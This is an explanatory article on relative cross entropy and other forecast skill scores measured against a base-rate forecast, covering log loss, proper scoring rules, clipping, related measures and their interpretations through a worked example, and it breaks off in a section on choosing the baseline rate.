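# Relative cross entropy and other skill scores measured against a base-rate forecast

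## How are probability forecasts scored, and why is a reference forecast needed?

A skill score measures how much better a set of forecasts did than a simple reference forecast. Meteorologists use skill scores to judge weather forecasts. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) notes that the UK Met Office uses them as headline measures, and lists other uses in macroeconomics, medicine, baseball and association football. Relative cross entropy is a skill score that compares a model's probabilities with a forecast that gives every case the same probability.

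A probability forecast of a yes-or-no event is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults within a year. One outcome rarely settles whether such a forecast was good, because a 30% chance of rain is consistent with both rain and a dry day. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts against what happened and average the scores. They also need the *base rate*, the share of cases in which the event occurs.

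In an invented example, a modeller builds a model from one set of cases, the training data, and tests it on 100 new ones, the test data. The event occurs in 20 of the test cases, so the base rate in the test data is 20%, the same as in the training data. The model gives 70 of the test cases a probability of 10%, and the event occurs in 7 of them. It gives the other 30 a probability of 60%, and the event occurs in 13.

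### Log loss and the Brier score

*Log loss* for a single case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If f is the forecast probability of the event, then

log loss = −ln f if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it does not.

A forecast of 100% for an event that happens costs nothing. As the forecast probability falls, the cost rises, slowly at first and then steeply. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950, uses a squared difference instead. With y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not,

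Brier score = (f − y)².

Lower is better under both. The table shows what three forecasts cost when the event happens.

| Forecast | Log loss (nats) | Log loss (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.152 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 6.644 | 0.980 |

Log loss can be measured in nats or bits. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, pointed out that the base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and base e gives what he called natural units, now usually nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, interpreted log loss in bits as a measure of data compression. Suppose someone transmits a long record of outcomes using a code that fits the forecast probabilities. An outcome with a forecast probability of one half takes one bit, one with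 a probability of one quarter takes two, and one with a probability of 1% takes between six and seven. Better forecasts allow a shorter message. Switching from nats to bits multiplies every loss by the same constant, so the ratio of two losses stays the same.

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their losses. In the example, the 10% forecasts have a log loss of 2.303 nats for each of the 7 events and 0.105 for each of the 63 non-events. The 60% forecasts have a log loss of 0.511 for each of the 13 events and 0.916 for each of the 17 non-events. The total is 44.97 nats, or 0.450 per case. The average Brier score of the same forecasts is 0.145. Machine-learning researchers call the average log loss *cross entropy*, and Ferrer and Ramos (2024) note in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that classifiers are widely trained to minimise it.

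The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.980, close to its maximum of 1, and lowering the forecast to 0.01% would hardly raise it. The same change would double the log loss, from 4.605 to 9.210 nats. Log loss has no maximum, so one forecast of exactly 0% for an event that then happens makes the average over the whole set infinite.

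The original Brier score, defined in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), is twice as large as the version in the table. It adds the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Most later authors count only the event itself when there are two possible outcomes.

### Proper scores

Brier wanted to address a practical problem: forecasters who knew the scoring system could often do better by "playing the system" than by reporting their honest judgement. Meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century. A score is *proper* if it can't be gamed in this way, meaning that a forecaster who believes an event has probability q gets the best expected score by forecasting q. It is *strictly* proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation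 and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), John McCarthy was the first to state this idea clearly, in 1956.

Log loss passes this test, and a little calculus shows why. Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability to be 20% and considers announcing some other number f. By the forecaster's own lights, the event will happen with probability 0.2 and cost −ln f, and it will fail to happen with probability 0.8 and cost −ln(1 − f). The expected loss is

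L(f) = −0.2 ln f − 0.8 ln(1 − f).

The derivative of the expected loss is −0.2/f + 0.8/(1 − f). Setting this to zero gives 0.8f = 0.2(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The second derivative is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum. The expected loss is 0.500 nats at f = 0.2, compared with 0.545 for a forecast of 10%, 0.526 for 30% and 0.929 for 1%. The same steps with q in place of 0.2 give f = q, which also minimizes the expected Brier score.

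Some plausible scores reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and reports f expects a loss of 0.2(1 − f) + 0.8f, which equals 0.2 + 0.6f. This is smallest at f = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting that the event is impossible. An evaluator who used this score would end up preferring forecasters who round everything to 0% or 100%.

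### Entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

The 0.500 nats in the calculation above has a name. *Entropy*, written H(p), is the log loss that remains when the forecaster gives every case its true overall rate p:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy of a two-outcome event with probability p = 0.2 is 0.500 nats. Shannon used the entropy formula to measure uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain in advance and is highest when both outcomes are equally likely.

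A forecaster who announces f when p is correct pays more than the entropy. The surplus is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(p, f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

When the correct probability is 20% and the forecast is 10%, the divergence is 0.044 nats, which is the difference, before rounding, between the 0.545 and 0.500 found earlier. The order of the arguments matters, so forecasting 20% when 10% is correct gives a different divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when f = p, which is another way of stating strict propriety.

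Every proper score has its own entropy and divergence (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). For the Brier score they are simpler, with entropy p(1 − p) and divergence (f − p)². In the same example, the entropy is 0.16 and the divergence is 0.01.

### Why a raw average means little

An average log loss of 0.450 can't be judged good or bad on its own, because a large part of any average loss comes from the events rather than the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster knows only the base rate and forecasts it every time. If the event occurs in 20% of cases, the average log loss is H(0.2), or 0.500. If it occurs in 2% of cases, the loss is H(0.02), or 0.098, which is about four fifths lower even though the forecaster has shown no more skill. Rare events produce a lower average loss because a low probability is nearly always close to the outcome.

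The model in the example separates its cases into a group where the event is fairly rare and a group where it is common, and its average log loss is 0.450. A constant forecast of 2% for the rarer event does not distinguish between cases, but its loss is 0.098, so ranking the two by average log loss would put it far ahead of the model.

Weather forecasts may be more accurate in one place or season only because the weather is steadier and so easier to forecast. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an expert group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, separates *accuracy*, the agreement between forecasts and outcomes, from *skill*, the accuracy relative to some reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery write that average scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. If the sets differ, a difference in scores reflects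 both the quality of the forecasts and the predictability of the events.

A reference forecast offers a way to allow for this. One scores the reference on the same cases as the model, and then asks how much of the distance between the reference and perfection the model has covered:

skill score = (score of the model − score of the reference) / (score of a perfect forecast − score of the reference).

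For this general form Wheatcroft cites Murphy and Daan (1985), while Gneiting and Raftery cite several other works, the earliest of them a paper by Murphy from 1973. A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast that does exactly as well as the reference gets 0, and a forecast that does worse gets a negative value. "Perfect" here means giving 100% to every event that happens and 0% to every event that does not. Such a forecast has a loss of zero under both log loss and the Brier score, so for these two the formula shrinks to

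skill score = 1 − (loss of the model / loss of the reference).

Brier's paper lists ten actual rain forecasts with a score of 0.19 on the original scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by forecasting 30% each time, for a score of 0.42. The skill score of the ten forecasts against that constant forecast is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. This formula gives the Brier skill score when used with the Brier score, and relative cross entropy when used with log loss and the base rate as the reference.

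Gneiting and Raftery point out that dividing by the reference forecast's score generally makes a skill score improper, even when the underlying score is proper. As an extreme case, suppose an evaluator computes a skill score from a single forecast, using log loss and a constant 20% reference. If the forecaster also believes the probability is 20%, an honest forecast matches the reference and earns a skill score of 0 whatever happens. But the reference's log loss is 1.609 nats if the event happens and only 0.223 if it does not, so the evaluator divides by a much smaller number in the likelier case. The forecaster can therefore raise the expected skill score to 0.46 by forecasting about 3%.

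This hedging works only if a single outcome can substantially change the reference loss. Over many independent cases, the average reference loss settles near a fixed value, and dividing by a fixed value does not change which forecast is best. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, and Gneiting and Raftery think similar arguments may hold for skill scores built on other proper scores.

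## How is relative cross entropy computed, and what else is it called?

Relative cross entropy (RCE) is the general skill score with log loss as the measure of accuracy and a constant forecast as the reference. Let CE stand for cross entropy, the average log loss over a set of cases. The *naive predictor* is a forecast that ignores all inputs and gives every case the same probability, normally the base rate. A perfect forecast has a cross entropy of zero, so the general skill score formula, multiplied by 100 to give a percentage, becomes

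RCE = 100 × (CE of the naive predictor − CE of the model) / CE of the naive predictor.

Relative cross entropy also equals 100 × (1 − CE of the model / CE of the naive predictor), so an evaluator needs only the ratio of the two losses to compute it.

### Twitter and the RecSys Challenges

Twitter's advertising engineers were using the name by 2019. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) wanted to predict the probability that a user would click on a video ad. They described RCE as the improvement in cross entropy over "the straw man, or the naive prediction". Their naive prediction always forecasts the average click-through rate of the training set (the share of displayed ads that users clicked). They gave the formula above and cited no earlier source. *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (Guo, Ktena and colleagues,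 2020), another Twitter advertising paper, used the same measure and the same "straw man" wording.

Two public competitions then adopted the definition almost word for word. The RecSys conference on recommender systems runs a yearly challenge, and Twitter supplied the data in 2020 and 2021. In *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline*, Belli, Ktena and colleagues (2020) released about 160 million examples of a user and a tweet, and asked entrants to predict whether the user would like, reply to, retweet or quote it. They changed "ad features" to "Tweet features" in the definition and little else. Belli, Tejani and colleagues (2021) repeated the definition in *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset*, for a dataset of about a billion examples.

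*Understanding Twitter Engagement with a Click-Through Rate-based Method* (2020) describes a team that submitted the naive predictor itself. The team's more elaborate model did very well on the team's own test data but significantly worse on the public leaderboard. Predicting a constant click-through rate for each type of engagement performed almost the same on both. Such an entry has an RCE of about zero because RCE measures improvement over the naive predictor.

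*Context-Based Tweet Engagement Prediction* (2023) calls the name "relative cross entropy" (RCE) "somewhat ambiguous", because *relative entropy* is an established name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. RCE compares the average losses of two forecasters on real outcomes and has no unit, whereas the divergence is measured in nats or bits.

### The calculation

An evaluator with a model, its training data and a set of test cases can compute RCE in six steps. The numbers below come from the example of 100 test cases, where the model forecasts 10% for 70 cases and 60% for the other 30.

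1. Take the base rate from the training data. Here it is 20%.
2. Forecast that constant for every test case and average the log loss. Each of the 20 events costs −ln 0.2 = 1.6094 nats, and each of the 80 non-events costs −ln 0.8 = 0.2231. The total is 50.04, so the naive loss is 0.5004 per case.
3. Score the model on the same 100 cases. Its total is 44.97, so its loss is 0.4497 per case.
4. Subtract the model's loss from the naive loss: 0.5004 − 0.4497 = 0.0507.
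5. Divide by the naive loss: 0.0507 / 0.5004 = 0.1013.
6. Multiply by 100. The RCE is 10.1%.

The model's log loss is about a tenth lower than the naive predictor's. In bits, the losses are 0.7219 for the naive predictor and 0.6488 for the model, and the reduction is still 10.1% because the unit cancels in the ratio.

Step 2 has a shortcut. The naive forecast never changes, so only the number of events in the test data matters. If r is the constant forecast and p is the share of test cases in which the event occurs, then

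CE of the naive predictor = −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

When r equals p, this is the entropy H(p). Twitter's published code relies on that special case. In its evaluation file, *metrics/rce.py*, the naive predictor forecasts the average outcome of the cases being evaluated, while papers by Twitter's staff use the training set's average. Both averages are 20% in the example, so both methods give 10.1%, but they give different scores when the averages differ.

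Step 3 calls for the same cases, which can be hard to arrange in a live system. When two advertising models run side by side on different users, each one picks its own ads and so generates its own test cases. Ktena and colleagues pooled the traffic from both models and scored each model on all of it, a measure they called *pooled RCE*. Guo and colleagues instead showed ads at random to 1% of their traffic, which gave them about 160,000 test cases representing the full range of ads that a model might have to score.

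The outcomes also have to be final. A user may click on an ad minutes or hours after it appears, so an evaluator who labels the ad too early can record no click when one comes later. Ktena and colleagues waited up to nine hours before finalizing their test labels.

Step 1 can also go wrong when modellers discard most of the non-events before training, as they often do because clicks are rare. Ktena and colleagues kept 5% of their non-events and gave them more weight to compensate. An evaluator who takes the base rate from such a sample has to apply the same weights. Suppose the training data in the example held 200 events and 800 non-events, and the modeller kept all the events but only 40 of the non-events. The unweighted base rate would be 200/240, or 83%. A naive predictor that forecast 83% for every test case would have a loss of 1.470, which would inflate the model's RCE to 69.4%. Giving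 each remaining non-event a weight of 20 restores the 20% base rate and the RCE of 10.1%.

### Clipping

Log loss has no maximum, so a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens would make the RCE of the whole test set minus infinity. Programmers avoid this by *clipping* the forecasts, which means raising every probability below a small limit ε to ε and lowering every probability above 1 − ε to 1 − ε.

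The choice of limit can matter a great deal. Suppose the model in the example had forecast 0% instead of 10% for one of the 7 events in its low group. The other 99 cases have a total loss of 42.67 nats, and the clipped case adds the negative natural logarithm of the limit.

| Clipping limit | Loss on the clipped case (nats) | RCE over all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.9% |
| 0.00001 (10⁻⁵) | 11.51 | −8.3% |
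| 0.0000001 (10⁻⁷) | 16.12 | −17.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.63 | −40.5% |

The same 100 forecasts score slightly better than the naive predictor under the first limit and far worse under the last. Three of these limits have been used in practice. According to the notes in Twitter's code, an old version clipped at 10⁻⁵ by default and the current one clips at 10⁻⁷. The default in MatchZoo, a Python library for matching texts, is 10⁻¹². Twitter's function also adds the limit a second time inside the logarithm, which would cut the loss on the clipped case to 15.42 and bring the RCE to −16.1%.

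In a test set of a million cases, one such mistake would change the score by only a few thousandths of a percentage point. The limit matters when the test set is small or the model often forecasts 0% or 100%. In those situations, nobody can reproduce a published RCE without knowing the limit.

### Averages, groups and classes

RCE is a ratio of two averages. Computing a percentage for each case and averaging those gives quite a different result. In the example, the naive predictor loses 1.609 nats on an event and only 0.223 on a non-event. The model gave 60% to 17 cases that turned out to be non-events, and lost 0.916 nats on each. That is 4.1 times the naive loss, so each of these cases would score −311%. The average of all 100 percentages is −13.7%, even though the model's total loss is lower than the naive predictor's. The small divisor for non-events causes this discrepancy, and it also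 rewards hedging when an evaluator computes a skill score from a single outcome.

The same rule applies to large datasets, which usually arrive in batches. Twitter's code keeps running averages of the outcomes and the losses, and divides one loss by the other only when someone asks for the overall score. The code also needs at least one event and one non-event. If all the outcomes are the same, their base rate is 0% or 100%, the naive loss is zero, and the division fails. A training base rate of 20% would avoid this, since the naive predictor's loss would still be 0.223 on each non-event.

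Averaging several complete RCEs is legitimate if the evaluator wants each group to count equally. The organisers of the 2020 challenge computed one RCE for each of the four types of engagement and averaged them. In 2021 they also divided tweet authors into five groups by number of followers and averaged the groups' scores. This would penalize a model that did well on popular authors and badly on obscure ones, even though popular authors supplied more of the cases.

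The four types of engagement are separate yes-or-no questions, because a user can both like and retweet the same tweet. When the possible outcomes exclude one another, as rain, snow and dry weather might in a simple forecast, each case has a single log loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. An example in MatchZoo's documentation has two cases, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.90 on the outcomes that occurred. The average loss is 0.746, whatever probabilities the other outcomes received.

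The naive predictor for several classes gives each class its share of the training data, and the RCE formula stays as it is. If three classes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in both the training and the test data, the naive loss is

−0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 1.030 nats.

A model with an average loss of 0.900 on the same cases would have an RCE of 12.6%.

### The same ratio under other names

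The ratio is much older than the name RCE. The economist Daniel McFadden proposed a version of it in 1974 for models of how people choose between options. Statisticians call it *McFadden's pseudo-R²* and usually write it as

pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(naive).

L is the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to all the observed outcomes together. For N independent cases, ln L equals −N times the average log loss. The factor −N cancels, so on the same cases and with the same baseline, pseudo-R² is RCE divided by 100. The usual baseline is an intercept-only model, which forecasts the base rate of its training data.

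The practical difference is that analysts normally compute pseudo-R² on the data they used to fit the model. A logistic regression can always reproduce the base rate by setting every coefficient except the intercept to zero. If it is fitted by maximum likelihood, its pseudo-R² on those data therefore can't be negative, and adding an input can't lower it, even if the input is pure noise. RCE on new cases can be negative, and adding an input can lower it. A model fitted to the 100 cases in the example, with one probability for each of the two groups, would assign the observed frequencies, 10% and 43.3%, and its pseudo-R² would be 0.135. The original model, which forecast the cases without seeing their outcomes, scores 0.101.

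Some programs for choice models also report a pseudo-R² against a baseline that gives every option an equal probability. With two outcomes, that baseline always forecasts 50% and has a loss of 0.693 nats. The model in the example would score 0.351 against it, which is higher than its score against the base rate even though its forecasts are the same.

Yi, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft call the measure *relative information gain* in *Predictive Model Performance* (2013), where they used it to judge models that predicted clicks on Bing search ads. They define it as one minus the ratio of log loss to the entropy of the click-through rate in the evaluation data. They credit it to two earlier papers on clicks in search advertising, by Graepel and colleagues (2010) and Xiong and colleagues (2012). They also describe it as a linear transformation of log loss, which is true as long as the test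 set stays the same, because the entropy is then constant.

Facebook's researchers report the ratio without subtracting it from one and call it *normalized entropy*. The paper usually cited for it is *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), by Xinran He and colleagues. *Memento* (2026), on ad recommendation at Facebook's parent company, Meta, still cites it. Lower values are better, and *Kunlun* (2026), a paper on large recommendation systems, gives the range as zero to infinity, with 0 for a perfect model and 1 for the baseline. *Kunlun* computes the base rate from the same examples as the model's loss. The model in our running example has a normalized entropy of 0.899.

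The Indian social media company ShareChat called the same quantity *normalized cross entropy* in a contest to predict app installations. *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation* (2023), which describes an entry, used plain log loss in its own tests because the entrants could not see the true installation rate, which they needed to compute the denominator. Log loss ranks models in the same order when they are tested on the same cases, since normalizing divides every model's loss by the same number.

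At Twitter, "normalized" referred instead to rescaling the forecasts. The function `lolly_nrce()` computes NRCE, a variant of RCE that first multiplies all forecasts by a constant so that their average matches the observed rate. The forecasts in the example average 25%, while the event occurs in 20% of the cases, so the constant is 0.8. The forecasts of 10% and 60% become 8% and 48%, and the score rises from 10.1% to 12.9%. Twitter's engineers used the difference between the two scores to estimate how much a simple correction of the average forecast could improve RCE. They warn that NRCE can mislead, because it hides errors in the average forecast that remain in the model's actual output.

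Meteorologists often call log loss in bits *ignorance*, Roulston and Smith's term. The *ignorance skill score* is one minus the ratio of the forecast's ignorance to that of a reference. The reference is usually *climatology*, the event's long-run base rate in past records. Some meteorologists instead report the difference between the two losses, which is 0.073 bits per case in the example.

The table shows how to convert each measure, provided that the cases and the baseline are the same.

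| Measure | Conversion from RCE | Value in the example | Usual source of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cross entropy (Ktena and colleagues) | – | 10.1% | Training data |
| Relative cross entropy (Twitter's code) | – | 10.1% | Data under evaluation |
| Normalized entropy | 1 − RCE/100 | 0.899 | Data under evaluation |
| Relative information gain | RCE/100 | 0.101 | Data under evaluation |
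| McFadden's pseudo-R² | RCE/100 | 0.101 | Data used to fit the model |
| Ignorance skill score | RCE/100 | 0.101 | Past records |

Percentage improvements are harder to convert. If a better model lowered normalized entropy by 3%, from 0.899 to 0.872, log loss on the same cases would also fall by 3%, because the baseline cancels out. RCE would rise from 10.1% to 12.8%, which someone could report as a gain of either 2.7 percentage points or 27%. Equal percentage cuts in loss add fewer points to RCE each time. As Twitter's engineers point out, a model with half the naive loss has an RCE of 50%, and halving its loss again raises RCE only to 75%.

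## Why does a positive value mean that the model beat the baseline?

One reason Belli and colleagues gave for using RCE in the Twitter challenge is that it shows whether a model does better or worse than the naive prediction. The formula subtracts the model's average log loss from the naive predictor's, then divides the result by the naive predictor's loss. That loss is positive because a constant forecast strictly between 0% and 100% never gives full probability to what happens, so every case adds some loss. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so RCE is positive exactly when the model's average log loss is lower than the naive predictor's.

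An RCE of zero means that the model tied with the baseline. It may have repeated the base rate, or it may have done better on some cases and worse by the same amount on others. A perfect record scores 100%, but there is no lower limit. A model at −100% has twice the baseline's loss. The Python machine-learning library scikit-learn has a function, *d2_log_loss_score*, that computes the same ratio as a fraction, and its documentation warns that a model "can be arbitrarily worse" than the baseline. *Understanding Twitter Engagement with a Click-Through Rate-based Method* tried forecasting a 100% chance of a retweet with a comment, which occurred in 0.7% of its data. The RCE was −79,442%, and it was finite only because of clipping.

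### The best constant forecast

Beating one constant forecast would mean little if another constant could do better. Among constants, though, the base rate of the test data always has the lowest log loss. Let ȳ be the share of test cases in which the event occurs, and let c be a constant forecast. Its average loss is

L(c) = −ȳ ln c − (1 − ȳ) ln(1 − c).

This is the expected loss from the proof that log loss is proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Its derivative simplifies to

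L′(c) = (c − ȳ) / (c(1 − c)).

The derivative is negative when c is below ȳ, zero at ȳ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when c equals the test base rate, ȳ. Any other constant has a loss that is higher by KL(ȳ, c).

In the example, where the event occurs in 20% of the test cases, a constant forecast of 10% has an RCE of −8.9%, 30% has −5.1%, and 50% has −38.5%. The Twitter team found the same pattern in real data. Users had liked 42.8% of the tweets in the team's training set. On likes, a constant forecast of 50% scored −1.3%, 30% scored −5.9%, and 10% scored −54.8%, while the training rate scored within 0.01 percentage points of zero.

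When the baseline is the test base rate, no constant forecast can score above zero, so a model with a positive RCE must have varied its forecasts from case to case. (If the baseline is a training rate that differs from the test rate, a constant forecast can beat it.) Variation alone isn't enough. Assigning the model's 100 forecasts to the cases at random would give an average loss of 0.632 nats and an RCE of −26.3%. The actual model scores 10.1% with the same forecasts because it gave the high ones mostly to cases where the event happened.

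MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, does a similar calculation for the Brier score. He treats each departure from the base rate as a stake, with a penalty equal to the square of its size and a gain if it goes in the same direction as the outcome. In the example, the departures are −0.1 for 70 cases and +0.4 for 30. The penalties average 0.055 per case and the gains average 0.070, so the model's Brier score is 0.015 better than the base rate's. MacKay advises forecasters whose departures go the wrong way on average to forecast the historical frequency instead.

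### What the size of the gain means

The model's loss in the example is 0.0507 nats per case lower than the naive predictor's. Exponentiating this difference gives a ratio of probabilities. If the cases are independent, the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole record is the product of the probabilities it gave to the outcomes that occurred. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) presents the total log score as the logarithm of this product. The naive predictor gave the 100 outcomes a joint probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻²², and the model gave them 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰. Both are tiny because they cover 100 uncertain events, but the model's is 159 times as high.

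The hundredth root of each product is a geometric mean, the typical probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It rises from 0.606 for the naive predictor to 0.638 for the model, an increase of 5.2%. *Reduced Perplexity* (2016) recommends measuring a forecaster's accuracy by the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean also rises, from 0.68 to 0.72, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because someone who forecast 0% for every case would have an arithmetic mean of 0.80, higher than the model's. That person's geometric mean would be zero.

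With base-2 logarithms, the gain is 0.073 bits per case, or 7.31 bits over the whole record, and 2 to the power 7.31 is again 159. A gain of one bit per case would mean that the model typically gave twice as much probability as the baseline to what happened. Du (2020) considers this direct meaning a reason to include log loss in every evaluation in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. Differences in other proper scores also show which forecaster did better, but Du argues that their size is harder to interpret without knowing the true probabilities.

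The table shows how the total builds up. The ratio is the model's probability for what happened divided by the naive predictor's.

| Model's forecast and outcome | Cases | Ratio per case | Bits saved per case | Bits saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, event | 7 | 0.5 | −1.000 | −7.00 |
| 10%, no event | 63 | 1.125 | 0.170 | 10.71 |
| 60%, event | 13 | 3 | 1.585 | 20.60 |
| 60%, no event | 17 | 0.5 | −1.000 | −17.00 |
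| All cases | 100 | – | 0.073 | 7.31 |

Roulston and Smith interpret log loss in bits as the length of a coded message that reports the outcomes. A code based on the naive predictor needs about 72.2 bits for the 100 outcomes, and one based on the model needs 64.9. The model's code therefore saves 10.1% of the bits, which is the RCE. Each event that followed a 10% forecast takes one bit more than under the naive code, but the savings on the 63 non-events that followed a 10% forecast more than make up for this.

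Kelly (1956) introduced the betting interpretation in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* to give Shannon's measure a meaning even when nothing is encoded. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of games, with some errors, before the bookmaker closes the betting. To make capital grow as fast as possible in the long run, the gambler should divide all of it among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. When the odds match the true frequencies, the capital then grows at the rate at which the wire transmits information. Hagedorn and Smith (2008), in *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with weather roulette*, turned this into a game for explaining forecasts to funders and other non-specialists. One player sets the odds from a reference forecast, and the other bets according to a competing forecast.

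In the example, a bookmaker who knows only the 20% base rate returns $5 for each dollar bet on the event and $1.25 for each dollar bet on the non-event. A bettor who follows a 60% forecast puts 60 cents of each dollar on the event and 40 cents on the non-event, and ends up with $3 if the event happens and 50 cents if it doesn't. These multipliers are the ratios in the table. After all 100 bets, 24 of which halved the capital, one dollar has become $159. Hagedorn and Smith would express this as an interest rate of 5.2% per bet. A positive RCE means that the bettor made a profit. The RCE is the bettor's growth rate, measured in bits, divided by the growth rate of someone who knew every outcome in advance.

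The factor of 159 is also a likelihood ratio, which statisticians use to compare two hypotheses on the same data. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) describes likelihood ratios and betting scores as the same thing. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) has forecasting models bet against one another and treats each model's share of the money as its credibility. If the model and the naive predictor began with equal shares, the model would finish with 99.4% of the money. That figure would be the probability that the model is correct only if one of the two had to be correct. Probably neither is correct, because the naive predictor does not account for a real difference between the groups, and the model's 60% forecasts came true only 43% of the time.

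### Limits of a positive score

The base rate is easy to beat, and a positive RCE does not show that a model beats a better simple rule. Suppose a single question, such as whether the event happened last time, sorts the 100 cases into the same two groups. A rule that forecast 10% for one group and 40% for the other would have an RCE of 13.4%, so the model would beat the base rate but lose to this rule. Wheatcroft (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology*, reports that ecology papers often omit even the easy comparison. He cites a survey of 119 ecology papers that ranked models against one another, of which only 55 reported any measure of how well the models fitted in absolute terms. The survey recommended that every such paper include a model with no explanatory variables, and Wheatcroft has suggested more flexible benchmarks.

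A positive score also does not show that a model is *well calibrated*, meaning that events with a forecast of 60% happen about 60% of the time. The model in the example is clearly overconfident in its high group and still scores 10.1%. A bettor who had staked 43% on the event in those 30 cases, instead of the model's 60%, would have finished with about $860 rather than $159. Good calibration does not prove skill either. Ferrer and Ramos point out that a system that always forecasts the base rate is perfectly calibrated but conveys nothing about individual cases. They argue that a miscalibrated system with a lower loss is better.

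Whether a forecast is useful depends on the decision. Roulston and Smith discuss a road authority that can pay to grit a road or risk a larger loss if the road freezes. Gritting makes sense when the probability of ice is higher than the cost of gritting divided by the loss it prevents. Suppose the 100 cases are winter nights, the event is ice, and ice on an untreated road costs £1,000. The table shows what the authority would spend in total if it treated the forecast probabilities as correct.

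| Cost of gritting for one night | Following the base rate | Following the model |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £5,000 (grits every night) | £5,000 (grits every night) |
| £300 | £20,000 (never grits) | £16,000 (grits on 30 nights) |
| £500 | £20,000 (never grits) | £22,000 (grits on 30 nights) |

The model makes no difference to the first authority, saves the second £4,000 and costs the third £2,000. The third loses money because it grits whenever the forecast is above 50%, but only 43% of the nights with a 60% forecast turn out icy. Roulston and Smith show that log loss is equivalent to an average over many such users, with extra weight on those whose protection costs either very little or nearly as much as the damage. A model with a positive RCE benefits these users as a whole, but may leave some worse off.

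The betting interpretation has a similar limit, because it assumes the gambler reinvests all winnings. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He should put the whole dollar on whichever outcome has the highest expected return, and his profit would no longer track log loss.

A gain on one set of cases may also not appear on another. Luck can produce a positive score in a small test set, and conditions can change even when the test set is very large. The Twitter team's more elaborate model, built with XGBoost (a program that combines many decision trees), had an RCE of 32.6% for likes on the team's own test data but −32.0% on the public leaderboard. Its score fell from 46.9% to 6.7% for retweets and from 35.2% to −3.2% for replies. The leaderboard data came from the week after the training data, and the team attributed the drops to this time gap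 and overfitting. Belli and colleagues had warned that models of Twitter behaviour can become outdated quickly as topics and hashtags change.

### Good rankings with negative scores

The XGBoost model scored −32.0% for likes even though it still tended to rank liked tweets above the others. The challenge also measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on how a model orders the cases, and the model's area was 0.66, compared with about 0.43 for random forecasts. But its probabilities were so far off that predicting the same constant probability for every tweet would have had a lower log loss. This can happen when forecasts are too extreme, or when they are too high or too low on average. The team did not report which of these problems the model had.

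Roulston and Smith think it reasonable to call a forecast "worse than useless" if it is more confident than climatology but less accurate, because it could lead a user to a worse decision than the long-run frequency would. That is fair for a user who can't adjust the probabilities, but a developer can. Ferrer and Ramos say that a system with a loss above the naive predictor's should be either discarded or put through *recalibration*, in which the developer learns a correction from cases that the model did not train on. One common method rescales and shifts the logarithms of the forecast probabilities to minimise log loss on those cases. With two outcomes and a positive scaling factor, this keeps the forecasts in the same order while pulling extreme ones back towards the base rate. If the recalibrated forecasts have an RCE above zero on further new cases, the original forecasts contained useful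 information that their stated probabilities had obscured.

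## Should the naive predictor use the training rate or the test rate?

In the example, the base rate is 20% in both the training and test data, so the naive predictor can use either. In practice the two rates usually differ, and people who publish RCE scores disagree about which to use.

Belli and colleagues chose the training rate in their paper on the 2020 RecSys Challenge. They kept it in 2021, when they used three weeks of data for training and a fourth for validation and testing. A training-rate baseline uses only information available before the test period began.

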